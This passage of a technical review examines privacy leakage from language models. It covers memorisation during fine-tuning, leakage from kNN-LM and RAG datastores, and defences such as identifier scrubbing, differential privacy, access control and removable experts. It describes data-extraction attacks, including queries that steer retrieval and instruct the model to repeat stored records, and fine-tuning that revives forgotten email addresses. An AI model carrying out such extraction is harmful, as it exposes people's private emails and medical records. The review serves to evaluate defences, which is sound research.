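|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| Output layer only | 39 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| Larger adapter | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapter | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

Training only the output layer gave the worst perplexity and by far the most leakage, even though it changes less than a third of the weights. The number of trained weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model will memorise. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the location of those weights also matters, because the output layer makes the model's prediction.

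The results for adapters are less consistent. The team also planted 50 copies of a six-digit canary and measured its exposure, where a value of about 20 would mean reliable extraction. The smaller adapter had the lowest exposure on all three datasets. The larger one reached 14.5 and 12.4 on two of them, higher than the output layer's 10.8 and 12.0, even though it did well against membership inference. A provider that checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong adapter. GPT-2 is also an old model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) revisits the question for LoRA adapters and argues for more informative measures.

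### Predicting which secrets will leak

A provider would like to know which secrets an attacker could extract, so it can deal with those first. Noor and colleagues found that membership scores are a poor guide to this.

The researchers tested whether three scores could distinguish the training canaries they extracted from those they did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Across the ordinary and clipped models together, the AUC was 0.69 for the model's loss on the secret, 0.69 for exposure and 0.54 for a recent membership attack that compares losses over short windows of text. In the separate test with other recipes, however, the same attack distinguished training canaries from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 on several models.

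In this experiment, the number of copies predicts extraction much better than the loss does. Ranking LLaMA's canaries by how often they appeared gives an AUC of 0.96 (calculated here from the extraction rates under ordinary training), compared with 0.70 for the loss. Only the provider can count the copies, but it can do so without a trained model. The method would be less accurate on natural text, where other things vary besides frequency.

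Borkar and colleagues were much better at predicting which passages a model would memorise, and they did it without fine-tuning that model. They measured how well the model already predicted a passage and how much its loss fell after a single training step on that passage, which they then undid. A classifier learned from one earlier fine-tuning run how these measurements relate to memorisation. On Enron emails, its AUC was 0.985 for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

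The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Borkar and colleagues separate passages that a model will reproduce for 50 tokens from the rest of the archive, most of which is too unusual to be at much risk. Noor and colleagues compare one email address or phone number with another. A classifier that finds boilerplate well may not predict which of two phone numbers will leak, and it was not designed to detect secrets much shorter than 50 tokens.

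### Later fine-tuning can revive old secrets

Training a model further on other text tends to make earlier secrets harder to extract. However, *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who can fine-tune the model may be able to recover some of them.

One attack was tested on a version of GPT-2 that had learned which email address belonged to which Enron employee and had then been trained further on Wikipedia text. Before the attack, the model gave 42 of 100 addresses when asked for them. The attack has the model guess addresses for a list of names, keeps the 50 guesses to which it assigns the highest probability, and trains a small adapter on them. Afterwards, the model gave 63 of the 100 addresses. The attacker needs no genuine addresses. Even when the model had never trained on the listed names and none of the guesses was a target address, recovery rose from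 42 to 57.

To test whether the adapters simply teach the model how Enron addresses look, Li and colleagues attached the same adapters to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. That model gave 13 of them both with and without the adapters, presumably because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. The gain on the original model therefore depended on what it had learned earlier.

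Across six models from three families, the attack recovered 6 to 21 more addresses per hundred. The attacker must be able to see token probabilities and fine-tune the model, so the attack threatens providers that release their model's weights or let customers customise it, but not those that only return text.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random codes. Phone numbers have no connection to their owners' names either, so they are probably harder to recover this way than company email addresses. The attack also gained almost nothing after training meant specifically to make the model forget the pairs. Recovery rose from 71.0% to 71.3% in one test and stayed at 32.0% in a stronger one.

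## Reducing leakage from a private datastore

Training choices such as early stopping and clipping limit what a model's weights retain, but they don't protect a datastore, which holds the private text word for word. Huang and colleagues tested several ways to protect one. They started from their best predictor, the fine-tuned model with a private datastore. It had a perplexity of 16.12 on Enron mail, leaked 54 identifiers and allowed 656 reconstructions. Removing identifiers raised perplexity only slightly. Most of the other defences did worse than simpler systems in the same paper.

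### Removing identifiers

The team replaced every phone number, email address and web address in the private emails with either GPT-2's end-of-document marker, a fixed dummy such as "123-456-789", or a random identifier of the same type from public text. They cleaned both the datastore and the emails used for fine-tuning.

A kNN-LM normally uses the same encoder for the stored contexts (the keys) and the current text (the query). Huang and colleagues also tried separate encoders, fine-tuning one on cleaned emails and the other on the originals.

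| Replacement | Encoder trained on cleaned emails | Perplexity | Identifiers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 16.12 | 54 |
| End-of-document marker | Both | 16.83 | 0 |
| | Query only | 16.24 | 0 |
| | Key only | 16.32 | 16 |
| Dummy identifier | Both | 16.51 | 0 |
| | Query only | 16.29 | 0 |
| | Key only | 16.16 | 22 |
| Random public identifier | Both | 16.38 | 0 |
| | Query only | 16.29 | 1 |
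| | Key only | 16.20 | 23 |

Cleaning both encoders with random public identifiers reduced the total gain over the public model, 0.63 nats per token, by 0.016. Cleaning only the query encoder, with the end-of-document marker, reduced it by 0.007. Both reductions are tiny, as expected if phone numbers contribute almost nothing to predicting new mail. The marker did worst when both encoders trained on it, probably because GPT-2 has learned that unrelated text follows the marker, which here appears mid-sentence.

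A query encoder trained on the original emails can leak a phone number from its weights, even if the datastore is clean, because it is also the language model. In one pass over the prompt, it produces both the search vector and the model's own next-token probabilities. The key encoder only produces vectors, which the system compares but never turns into text. It can change which entries the search finds, but the tokens in those entries are already clean. A provider can therefore train the key encoder on the original emails and keep slightly better prediction.

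The one phone number in the table is harder to explain, since neither the cleaned datastore nor the cleaned query encoder should have contained it. It may be a public number that also appears in Enron mail.

### How much the zeros prove

Huang and colleagues counted only leaks of identifiers that their regular expressions had found in the private emails. The paper doesn't state how they found the strings to replace during cleaning, but it describes only one set of expressions. If they used that set for both steps, cleaning removed exactly the strings they later searched for, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Any phone number the expressions missed would have stayed in the datastore and could have leaked without being counted.

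A different detector, or people reading a sample of the output, would have made a better test. One of the paper's sample emails contains a password and another gives the size of a loan, and regular expressions for phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses would catch neither. The team also did not run the untargeted attack on the cleaned systems. Replacing a phone number changes only a few words of an email, so most of the 656 reconstructions would probably still pass the similarity threshold.

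The evidence that cleaning the datastore raises perplexity only slightly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects private data. The study did not test an even simpler system that pairs a cleaned datastore with the unmodified public model. With the original datastore, that pairing reached a perplexity of 18.41, and the stored tokens are its only source of private identifiers.

### Swapping in public text

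For whole emails, where nobody can list the private details in advance, Huang and colleagues tried replacing the private datastore with a public one, then adding some private records back. The public data was Wikipedia articles for Enron and published case reports for the medical transcriptions. They used the fine-tuned model as the encoder throughout.

| Datastore | Enron perplexity | Enron reconstructions | Medical perplexity | Medical reconstructions |
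|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | 16.12 | 656 | 6.61 | 812 |
| None | 20.63 | 620 | 12.00 | 769 |
| Public only | 21.46 | 561 | 11.32 | 759 |
| Public + 5,000 emails or 1,000 transcriptions | 21.58 | 579 | 10.54 | 773 |
| Public + 10,000 emails or 2,000 transcriptions | 21.23 | 595 | 9.29 | 787 |
| Public + 50,000 emails or 3,000 transcriptions | 19.16 | 617 | 8.26 | 799 |
| Public + all private records | 19.02 | 632 | 6.84 | 804 |

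On Enron, the public datastore made prediction worse than using no datastore. The paper reports that it reduced reconstructions by 14.5% compared with the system using the private datastore. Compared with the fine-tuned model alone, it reduced reconstructions by 9.5% and increased the loss by 0.04 nats.

Part of that perplexity penalty comes from how the team chose λ, the datastore's share of the mixture. The lowest value they tried was 0.1, so the datastore always had at least a tenth of the weight. If the retrieved neighbours never include the right token, a λ of 0.1 multiplies its probability by 0.9 and adds −ln(0.9) = 0.105 nats to the loss. Adding a Wikipedia datastore to the untouched public model raised its perplexity on Enron from 30.28 to 33.60, a 0.104-nat increase in loss. Wikipedia was therefore almost no help in predicting email, and a search that included λ = 0 would have switched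 the datastore off. Case reports are much closer to medical transcriptions than Wikipedia is to email, and a public datastore of case reports improved on the fine-tuned model by 0.06 nats.

Adding the first 5,000 private emails back to the datastore did not help. With 50,000 emails, the system predicted text 0.07 nats better than the fine-tuned model alone and leaked about as much. The improvement was steadier on the medical text. With 3,000 transcriptions, the system predicted 0.37 nats better than the fine-tuned model alone, but 30 more records could be reconstructed.

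No mixture could remove much of the leakage, because the fine-tuned model leaked nearly as much with no datastore. Huang and colleagues chose these defences because they saw the private datastore as the main cause of leakage, but their medical results contradict this view. In those results, the public model with a private datastore (perplexity 9.70, 122 reconstructions) had lower perplexity and fewer reconstructions than the fine-tuned model with a public datastore. On Enron, the public model with a private datastore had a perplexity of 18.41 and 591 reconstructions, both lower than for any of the three larger mixtures. A provider worried about whole records would do better to drop the fine-tuning first.

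### Separate encoders over a public datastore

The team also varied the two encoders while keeping the datastore public. "Mixed" below means an encoder fine-tuned on all the private records plus a number of public records equal to 5% of the private ones. This ratio gave the best perplexity of the seven they tried.

| Key encoder | Query encoder | Enron perplexity | Enron reconstructions | Medical perplexity | Medical reconstructions |
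|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 21.46 | 561 | 11.32 | 759 |
| Public | Public | 33.60 | 0 | 22.55 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Public | 31.57 | 54 | 23.01 | 7 |
| Public | Fine-tuned | 22.90 | 451 | 11.36 | 689 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 21.10 | 601 | 12.32 | 773 |
| Fine-tuned | Mixed | 21.12 | 545 | 12.47 | 707 |
| Mixed | Fine-tuned | 21.43 | 498 | 12.36 | 692 |

Fine-tuned keys with public queries substantially raise perplexity on Enron, from 21.46 to 31.57. This loss of 0.39 nats is as much as fine-tuning gained. Huang and colleagues recommend this setup and say it greatly reduces extraction while raising perplexity only slightly, but the public model with no datastore predicts better (30.28) and leaks nothing. On the medical text, leaving both encoders public gives lower perplexity and less extraction than the recommended setup.

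The source of the 54 reconstructions is also unclear. That system's language model is public and its stored tokens come from Wikipedia, so the private emails could only have affected the order in which the search returned Wikipedia text.

The mixed encoder improved perplexity from 21.46 to 21.10, but reconstructions rose from 561 to 601, even though the paper claims that it also reduces privacy risk. The count is lower only in comparison with the original system, which had 656 reconstructions and a perplexity of 16.12. On the medical text, the mixed encoder was worse on both measures.

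The paper's conclusion reports that these defences reduce utility by 24.1%, with a perplexity of 21.12. In the table, however, 24.1% is the reduction in reconstructions for a different system, which uses mixed keys and has a perplexity of 21.43. Perplexity rises 31%, from 16.12 to 21.12, a loss of 0.27 nats, or 43% of the gain from private text.

One combination, public keys with fine-tuned queries, does look useful. On the medical data, it predicted slightly better than the fine-tuned model alone (perplexity 11.36 against 12.00) and produced 689 reconstructions instead of 769, which is still a lot of leaked text. On Enron, it cut reconstructions from 620 to 451 but raised the loss by 0.104 nats, almost the largest increase that useless neighbours can cause at λ = 0.1. The protection there apparently came from giving a tenth of the probability to irrelevant words, which disrupted the attack.

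### Encoders trained with differential privacy

Huang and colleagues next kept the private datastore and fine-tuned the encoder with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Their table labels both results ε = 5, but the text shows that the one with better predictions used ε = 10, a weaker privacy guarantee.

| Encoder, with private datastore | Perplexity | Identifiers extracted | Reconstructions |
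|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 17.55 | 44 | 651 |
| Public, no fine-tuning | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 29.17 | 7 | 54 |

In the last row, private training at ε = 5 made the system 0.46 nats worse than the public model, which reaches a perplexity of 18.41 with the same datastore and uses no privacy budget for training. A provider can always skip private training, so the gap more likely reflects a poor choice of learning rate or other settings than an unavoidable effect of strict privacy. The low leak counts in that row are also unimpressive, since a system that predicts Enron mail this badly will reproduce little of it.

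At ε = 10 the leak barely changed, because DP-SGD limits how much any one email can affect the encoder's weights but doesn't limit what the datastore reveals. If the provider deleted one email from the archive and rebuilt the system, the weights would come out much the same, but the email's entries would disappear from the datastore, and a prompt that used to retrieve its phone number would no longer do so. Differential privacy is supposed to hide that difference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each lookup adds to the privacy loss and that the finished system is not differentially private, so the ε in the table describes only the encoder.

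The paper gives the same explanation for a second set of results, where it cannot apply. With the ε = 10 encoder and a *public* datastore, perplexity was 22.83 and the attack produced 540 reconstructions. That count is surprisingly high, because all the private text in the system had passed through DP-SGD, so the guarantee covered everything the system could output.

Perhaps ε = 10 is too loose, since it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000 when one record is added or removed. It seems more likely that the attack mostly recovered disclaimers and form letters. Differential privacy protects what is particular to one email, but a model can still learn a paragraph that appears in thousands of them. If the attack did this, most of the Enron text reconstructed throughout the study was shared across emails rather than private to anyone. Counting how many emails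 contain each reconstructed passage would settle the question.

### Adding noise to the lookup

To protect the stored records themselves, a provider has to randomise what the search returns. But a kNN-LM searches once per token, and each search adds to the privacy loss, ε. If each search added 0.1, a 100-token reply would reach ε = 10 by simple addition. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the loss still grows with use.

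One remedy is to deduct privacy budget only from the records that contribute to each answer. In the method of *Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (2023), a query uses almost none of the budget of records outside its neighbour set, so a small budget can cover thousands of queries. But a text generator that makes one query per token would use a thousand queries to produce ten replies of 100 tokens.

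Another approach is to incur the privacy loss only once, when the datastore is released. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (Abouelenein and Torki, 2026) sorts records into buckets of similar contexts, counts the labels in each bucket, adds noise to every count and releases only the noisy counts. Anyone can then query these counts without limit. At ε = 5, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6% on seven classification tasks with 2 to 14 possible labels.

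Language modelling would be much harder. Each of their records adds one vote to a bucket in each of the method's hash tables, whereas a 100-token email adds 100 votes. To hide the whole email at ε = 5, even with a single table, the noise on each count would need a scale of 100/5 = 20. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and the largest of 50,000 such noise values is typically around 20 × ln(25,000), or about 200. The right token would therefore need about 200 votes in its bucket to stand out. Common phrases could occur often enough for that, but the names and rare facts that a datastore helps with most could not.

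*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) comes closest to a test on private email. It gives GPT-2 an Enron datastore and compares two noisy methods at several budgets. One method adds noise to the keys, while the other splits the datastore into 50 parts, gets a candidate token from each and adds noise to the vote. The table shows perplexity, with the number of leaked identifiers in brackets.

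| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy keys | 5.85 (0) | 3.54 (0) | 5.13 (0) | 2.91 (0) |
| Noisy vote | 42.17 (0) | 4.22 (0) | 2.96 (0) | 2.83 (2) |

GPT-2 scored 3.31 (0) without a datastore and 2.87 (13) with an unprotected one. With noisy keys, the system did worse than with no datastore until ε reached 20. The noisy vote kept most of the benefit at ε = 10 but is slow, taking 2.8 seconds per token on court judgments, compared with 0.08 for ordinary retrieval.

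These perplexities are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' 16.12, because they were measured on text the system generated instead of held-out emails. A system can score well on this measure by repeating itself. The results are also erratic. With noisy keys, perplexity got worse when the budget loosened from 5 to 10. The unprotected system leaked only 13 web addresses and no phone numbers or email addresses, so there was little leakage for a defence to reduce.

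The noisy-key method adds noise to the keys but leaves the stored tokens unchanged, so when the search picks an entry, its exact token still counts towards the output. The stated ε therefore covers the keys but not the generated text. On the court judgments, with a larger model (Qwen3-4B), the leak rate at ε = 1 was 13.45%, compared with 19.08% for an unprotected datastore and 2.03% for no datastore.

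Yao and colleagues argue for dropping the formal guarantee. Their defence multiplies all keys and queries by the same secret random matrix, which shortens the vectors to 100 numbers and roughly preserves the similarities between them. On Enron it scored 2.89 with no leaks. The small distortions in similarity are meant to let a similar but harmless entry rank above the sensitive one. For example, if the closest stored context has a similarity of 0.80 with the prompt and the second closest has 0.75, the second will rank above the first about 11% of the time, by the paper's approximation (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors).

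But this chance falls to zero as the match becomes exact. Two identical vectors are still identical after multiplication by the same matrix, so the right entry stays in first place when an attacker supplies the exact words before a secret. This is hard to reconcile with the team's test on 5,000 web pages, where the attacker prompted with each page's first sentence and the projection still cut leaks from 269 to 17. Something other than reshuffled neighbours may have caused the drop, and a provider should find out what before relying on the projection.

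### Protecting the output without a datastore

Stronger results exist for systems that keep private text in trained weights and add the protection as they release each token. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a total ε of 5.248 for almost 100,000 predictions, enough for about a thousand 100-token replies. The perplexity was nearly 2.5 points lower than DP-SGD's at ε = 8.

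*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses a different kind of guarantee, which limits how much the output reveals about which records a model trained on. The method trains 128 small adapters, each on a different half of the records, and secretly chooses one as the real one. All 128 vote on each token, and the system adds noise to the chosen adapter's vote only where the adapters disagree. With GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, this kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. After a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether a record was in the chosen half could be right at most 51.08% of the time.

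However, the guarantee does not stop the system from repeating a secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made adapters memorise a canary and found a setting at which an observer could not tell whether the chosen adapter was one of these. The system still produced the canary at about the same rate either way.

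## Private passages in the prompt and private data in detachable modules

Few companies use a kNN-LM. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as the current default for companies that want a model to answer questions about their own documents. A RAG system splits the documents into passages and turns each into a vector. When a user asks a question, the system finds the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds their text to the prompt. The model then writes an answer without any change to its weights. If the answer reveals a private document, the model copied it from the prompt rather than from its training data.

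### Copying compared with recall

An attacker needs less to extract private data that the model can copy from its prompt than data it must recall from training. To make a fine-tuned model recall a phone number, the attacker usually needs the words that preceded it in training, and even then the model may not produce a number that appeared only once. With RAG, a query on roughly the right topic can be enough to retrieve a record, even if the datastore holds only one copy, and the attacker then has to get the model to repeat it.

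A model also tends to reproduce private text more exactly from its prompt than from its weights. It can get any digit wrong when recalling a string of digits from its weights, but it can easily copy digits that are in its prompt. The only advantage of having private data in the prompt rather than the weights is that it is easier to delete, although copies of a deleted passage may survive in saved conversations.

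Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed that such copying was easy with the chat models of the time. They used a datastore of either 500,000 Enron emails or 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and each query retrieved two records. The attacker could only send queries and read the answers. Each query combined text that steered the search with an instruction to repeat the retrieved records. The table shows the results of 250 queries per test. A "copied run" is at least 20 consecutive tokens from the datastore.

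| Model | Enron: queries yielding a copied run | Enron: identifiers extracted | Medical: queries yielding a copied run | Medical: records on a chosen disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 54 | 107 | 107 | 89 |
| Llama-2 13B | 95 | 256 | 96 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 116 | 205 | 115 | 148 |

The identifier and disease columns come from targeted attacks, and the copied runs come from untargeted ones. On Enron, the two larger models output nearly one identifier per query. All three models had safety training, but it evidently did not prevent these leaks.

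These models are long out of date, but later tests have also found heavy leakage. In *RAG-CT* (2026), one automated attack obtained at least one personal item from 72% of its queries in one setting and from every query in another. Yao and colleagues also attacked a RAG system built on GPT-2 and Enron emails. It leaked 217 identifiers (including 125 phone numbers), while their unprotected kNN-LM leaked 13. The gap was much smaller with Qwen3-4B and court judgments, where the leak rate was 21.3% for RAG and 19.1% for the kNN-LM.

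Simple defences have had mixed results. Zeng and colleagues had a model summarise the retrieved passages before the answering model received them. This cut untargeted leakage by about half, but the targeted attack on Enron extracted more identifiers than before. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the query, including phone numbers if the attacker asks for them. *RAG-CT* reports only marginal reductions from summarising and rephrasing on medical conversations. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a defence that acts while the model generates text. On one medical dataset, it reduced the number of prompts that produced copied text from 152 to 109, which is still too many for any hospital to accept.

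A provider can also reject suspicious queries or set a minimum similarity between the query and any retrieved passage. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, point out that a strict minimum also excludes moderately relevant passages, which makes answers worse. Zeng and colleagues observed this trade-off on both of their datasets.

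### Does retrieval reduce recall from the weights?

Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can protect a model's training data. They used GPT-Neo 1.3B, whose training data includes the Enron emails, and sent it 5,000 prompts designed to elicit identifiers. The model produced 245 email addresses from its training data without retrieval, but only 2 with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. In a separate test, they gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training emails, and retrieval reduced the number of successful reconstructions from 213 to 70.

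The protection depends on having a harmless datastore. When the datastore held a different email archive, the model leaked 42 identifiers from its training data, down from 306, but it also leaked 151 from the datastore.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether the protection lasts through a conversation. They attacked three larger models over ten turns, again with Enron as the training data and Wikipedia as the datastore. To avoid counting copied text as recall, they counted an email address or phone number only if it was absent from the model's input at that turn. This rule excluded 29% to 53% of the matches in their main experiment. The table gives the average number of items leaked per conversation.

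| Model | Earlier turns | No retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Pythia-12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

Retrieval reduced leakage in every case, but much less when the system kept earlier turns in the prompt, as chatbots normally do. Keeping just one previous turn raised leakage to about the same level as keeping the full history.

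Most of the benefit also had little to do with retrieval. With history cleared, Khaderi and colleagues got 91% to 99.5% of the reduction when they inserted random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones. This is probably because a phrase such as "My email address is" looks less like part of an Enron email when it follows an encyclopaedia article. An earlier turn containing email text would restore the resemblance.

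The model may have guessed some of the leaked addresses, since Enron addresses usually combine a first and last name. With retrieval and full history, it could have built 42% to 54% of the counted addresses from names in its input or its own reply. Excluding these addresses did not change the pattern.

An average reduction can also hide the records that remain exposed. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model would correctly continue each of 50,000 web passages for 32 tokens, with and without a retrieved document in front. They counted a passage as extractable if its log-probability was above −16, which corresponds to a perplexity below 1.65 on those tokens. Adding a document mostly affected passages near this threshold. Many stopped being extractable and a smaller number became extractable, while the passages that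 the model had memorised best stayed extractable. The document made less difference when the true prefix was longer.

A provider that fine-tunes a model on private text and then adds retrieval should therefore expect the weights to still leak some of that text. If the datastore also contains private data, that data can leak too.

### Accuracy on stored facts and perplexity on new text

RAG studies usually measure utility by answer accuracy, which makes their gains hard to compare with those from fine-tuning. In Yao and colleagues' test on court judgments, retrieval raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 90.2 to 97.3. That seven-point gain can't be converted into nats per token.

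The two measures also test different abilities. In a held-out perplexity test, the system has to predict new text from similar old text. In a question-answering test, the answer is normally in the datastore, and the system has to find it. If a nurse asks which dose a patient takes, the correct answer discloses part of the patient's record, and whether that is a gain or a leak depends only on who reads it.

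Yao and colleagues report that RAG lowered GPT-2's perplexity on Enron from 3.31 to 1.58, but this is again perplexity on generated text, so it does not show a gain on new email.

Min and colleagues ran the missing held-out test with their SILO model, comparing retrieval into the prompt with a kNN-LM on Enron emails and MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital notes. Their comparison model, Pythia, has no datastore, but its training data included Enron emails.

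| System | Enron perplexity | Nats gained | Hospital notes perplexity | Nats gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 13.2 | 0 | 19.0 | 0 |
| SILO, passage in the prompt | 9.9 | 0.29 | 15.6 | 0.20 |
| SILO, kNN-LM | 5.9 | 0.81 | 6.6 | 1.06 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.65 | 13.1 | 0.37 |

Placing a passage in the prompt gave only about a third of the kNN-LM's gain on email and a fifth on hospital notes. A kNN-LM changes the next-token probabilities directly, while a passage in the prompt helps only as far as the model can use it. SILO has 1.3 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably use the passage better. The Enron column also suggests that a datastore can match training on the same kind of email, though Pythia, which had that training, also differed from SILO in its other training data.

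The 1.06-nat gain on the hospital notes cannot come from predicting names or phone numbers, because the notes' identifiers were masked and Min and colleagues left the masked tokens out of the perplexity calculation. Some of the gain may come from passages that doctors copied from one note to the next.

Min and colleagues tested deletion by measuring SILO's perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, with and without the other six in the datastore. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with them and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of SILO with no datastore. Deletion removed about 0.25 of the 0.30 nats gained from the datastore. If private mail behaves similarly, deleting one employee's messages would remove most of the datastore's benefit in predicting that employee's writing. Min and colleagues did not measure extraction, and they acknowledge that SILO does not prevent copying from the datastore.

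No study appears to have compared RAG directly with fine-tuning by giving both the same private archive and running the same extraction attack on each. The closest is *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024), which found that models with private examples in the prompt were more vulnerable to membership inference than fine-tuned models of equal utility, because the models were far more confident about text in their prompts. However, the study's result concerns membership inference rather than extraction, and its private examples were part of the prompt itself, whereas a RAG attacker first has to make the search return the right record.

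### Access control

Ordinary file permissions may be the most effective protection for a RAG system, since the harm depends on who reads the answer. Each passage keeps the permissions of the document it came from, and the system searches only the passages that the current user may open. An employee who gets the model to repeat every retrieved word then learns only what they could already read in the original files. Unlike adding noise, this doesn't make answers less accurate for authorised readers.

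Any check on a private passage has to happen before the passage enters the prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a secret in the prompt can influence a model's other output even when the model refuses to reveal it. Telling the model to keep a document confidential is therefore a poor substitute for withholding it.

Shared conversations need a stricter rule, because the answer to a manager's question in a group chat may draw on files that the rest of the group cannot open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that the system check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. The paper would likewise let a person use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read all the text it was trained on, which would exclude almost everyone from using a model fine-tuned on a whole company's email.

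Few studies have measured how well such controls work in practice. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) lists a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which several customers shared one system. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to 0% over 1,000 queries after the database began to enforce permissions. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, leaks fell from two to none, which could be chance. The better argument for enforcing permissions in the database is that a model cannot copy a passage the database never returned.

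Permissions can still be wrong. *Permit* (2026) also warns that a model may combine or infer information in ways that document filters do not catch. For example, a harmless-looking calendar and a permitted staff list might together reveal who is on medical leave.

Access control also leaves part of the original dilemma unsolved. It protects the archive by denying the benefit of the documents to people who may use the model but not read them. It therefore doesn't help a bank that wants its public chatbot to learn from private correspondence.

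### Differentially private retrieval

For such users, a provider can add noise to the answers instead. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) limit the privacy loss by using the private documents only for the tokens that need them. In an answer such as "The usual dose is 40 mg", a public model can supply most of the words, and only the number has to come from a noisy vote over the private passages. At a privacy budget of about ε = 10, their system gave better answers than a model without retrieval.

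Yao and colleagues tested this method on the court judgments with Qwen3-4B:

| System | F1 | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| No datastore | 90.2 | 2.0% |
| Private retrieval, ε = 1 | 88.4 | 2.8% |
| Private retrieval, ε = 5 | 91.0 | 2.9% |
| Private retrieval, ε = 10 | 93.5 | 2.9% |
| Private retrieval, ε = 20 | 94.3 | 3.3% |
| Ordinary RAG | 97.3 | 21.3% |

At ε = 10, the system kept 46% of the gain from retrieval while the leak rate stayed within one percentage point of the rate with no datastore. At ε = 1, retrieval made the answers worse. The results were less encouraging on web pages with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where ε = 20 still allowed 203 leaks, compared with 358 for ordinary RAG.

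The larger difficulty, as with a kNN-LM, is that every query uses up some of the privacy budget. *Private-RAG* (2025) sets one budget for a series of queries and uses a privacy filter, a rule that stops the process before it exceeds that budget. This preserves the privacy guarantee, but the records that people ask about most will tend to exhaust their budgets first.

Two systems with the same ε may offer quite different protection. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of these methods, separates guarantees by what counts as one record, how many queries the budget covers and what the system releases. Protecting one passage for one query is a much weaker guarantee than protecting everything about a patient for a year with the same budget. A guarantee may also leave some information unprotected. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers the text of the answers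 but not the time the system takes to produce them, which may depend on the documents retrieved.

### Modules that an operator can switch off

Retrieval keeps private text out of the weights. FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe, puts the text into weights that an operator can remove. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer contains several interchangeable blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on pooled data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains an expert separately:

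1. The owner starts from a shared public model and makes a copy of its expert in every layer.
2. The owner trains the copy on private data alongside the original expert. The original and the rest of the public model stay frozen, so that experts from different owners remain compatible.
3. The owner also trains a vector that represents the private data. The router scores an expert by multiplying this vector with the token's internal vector, and it picks the experts with the highest scores.
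4. The operator combines everyone's experts and router vectors into one model. To remove a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and its vector.

No owner has to share any text. Shi and colleagues tried this with a public model of seven billion parameters and seven datasets that stood in for closed ones, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The average score across ten kinds of benchmark plus a science test set rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, an increase of 24%, although the abstract gives 41%. About half of the increase came from mathematics and code, where the public model had done very poorly. Removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

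The best version includes an optional step that adjusts the router after the experts are combined, using public text that resembles the private data. Strictly speaking, this weakens the promise of complete removal, because the remaining router vectors were adjusted while the deleted expert was present. Skipping the step lowers the average score by only about one point, to 51.3.

To measure extraction, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and prompted each model ten times with the first part of each document. They counted a document as extracted if any output was at least 90% similar to the original text.

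| Model | Mathematics score | Documents extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary model further trained on the mathematics data | 53.1 | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 48.5 | 0.7% |

The 0.1% extracted from the public model is text that a model can predict without having seen it. Measured from the public model's baseline, FlexOlmo had about 90% of the ordinary model's gain in mathematics and 40% of its extraction. This is a good tradeoff, but it comes from a single test on web pages and problem sets. The test also counts only long near-copies, so a model could leak every phone number in an archive without any of them being counted. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for owners of sensitive data.

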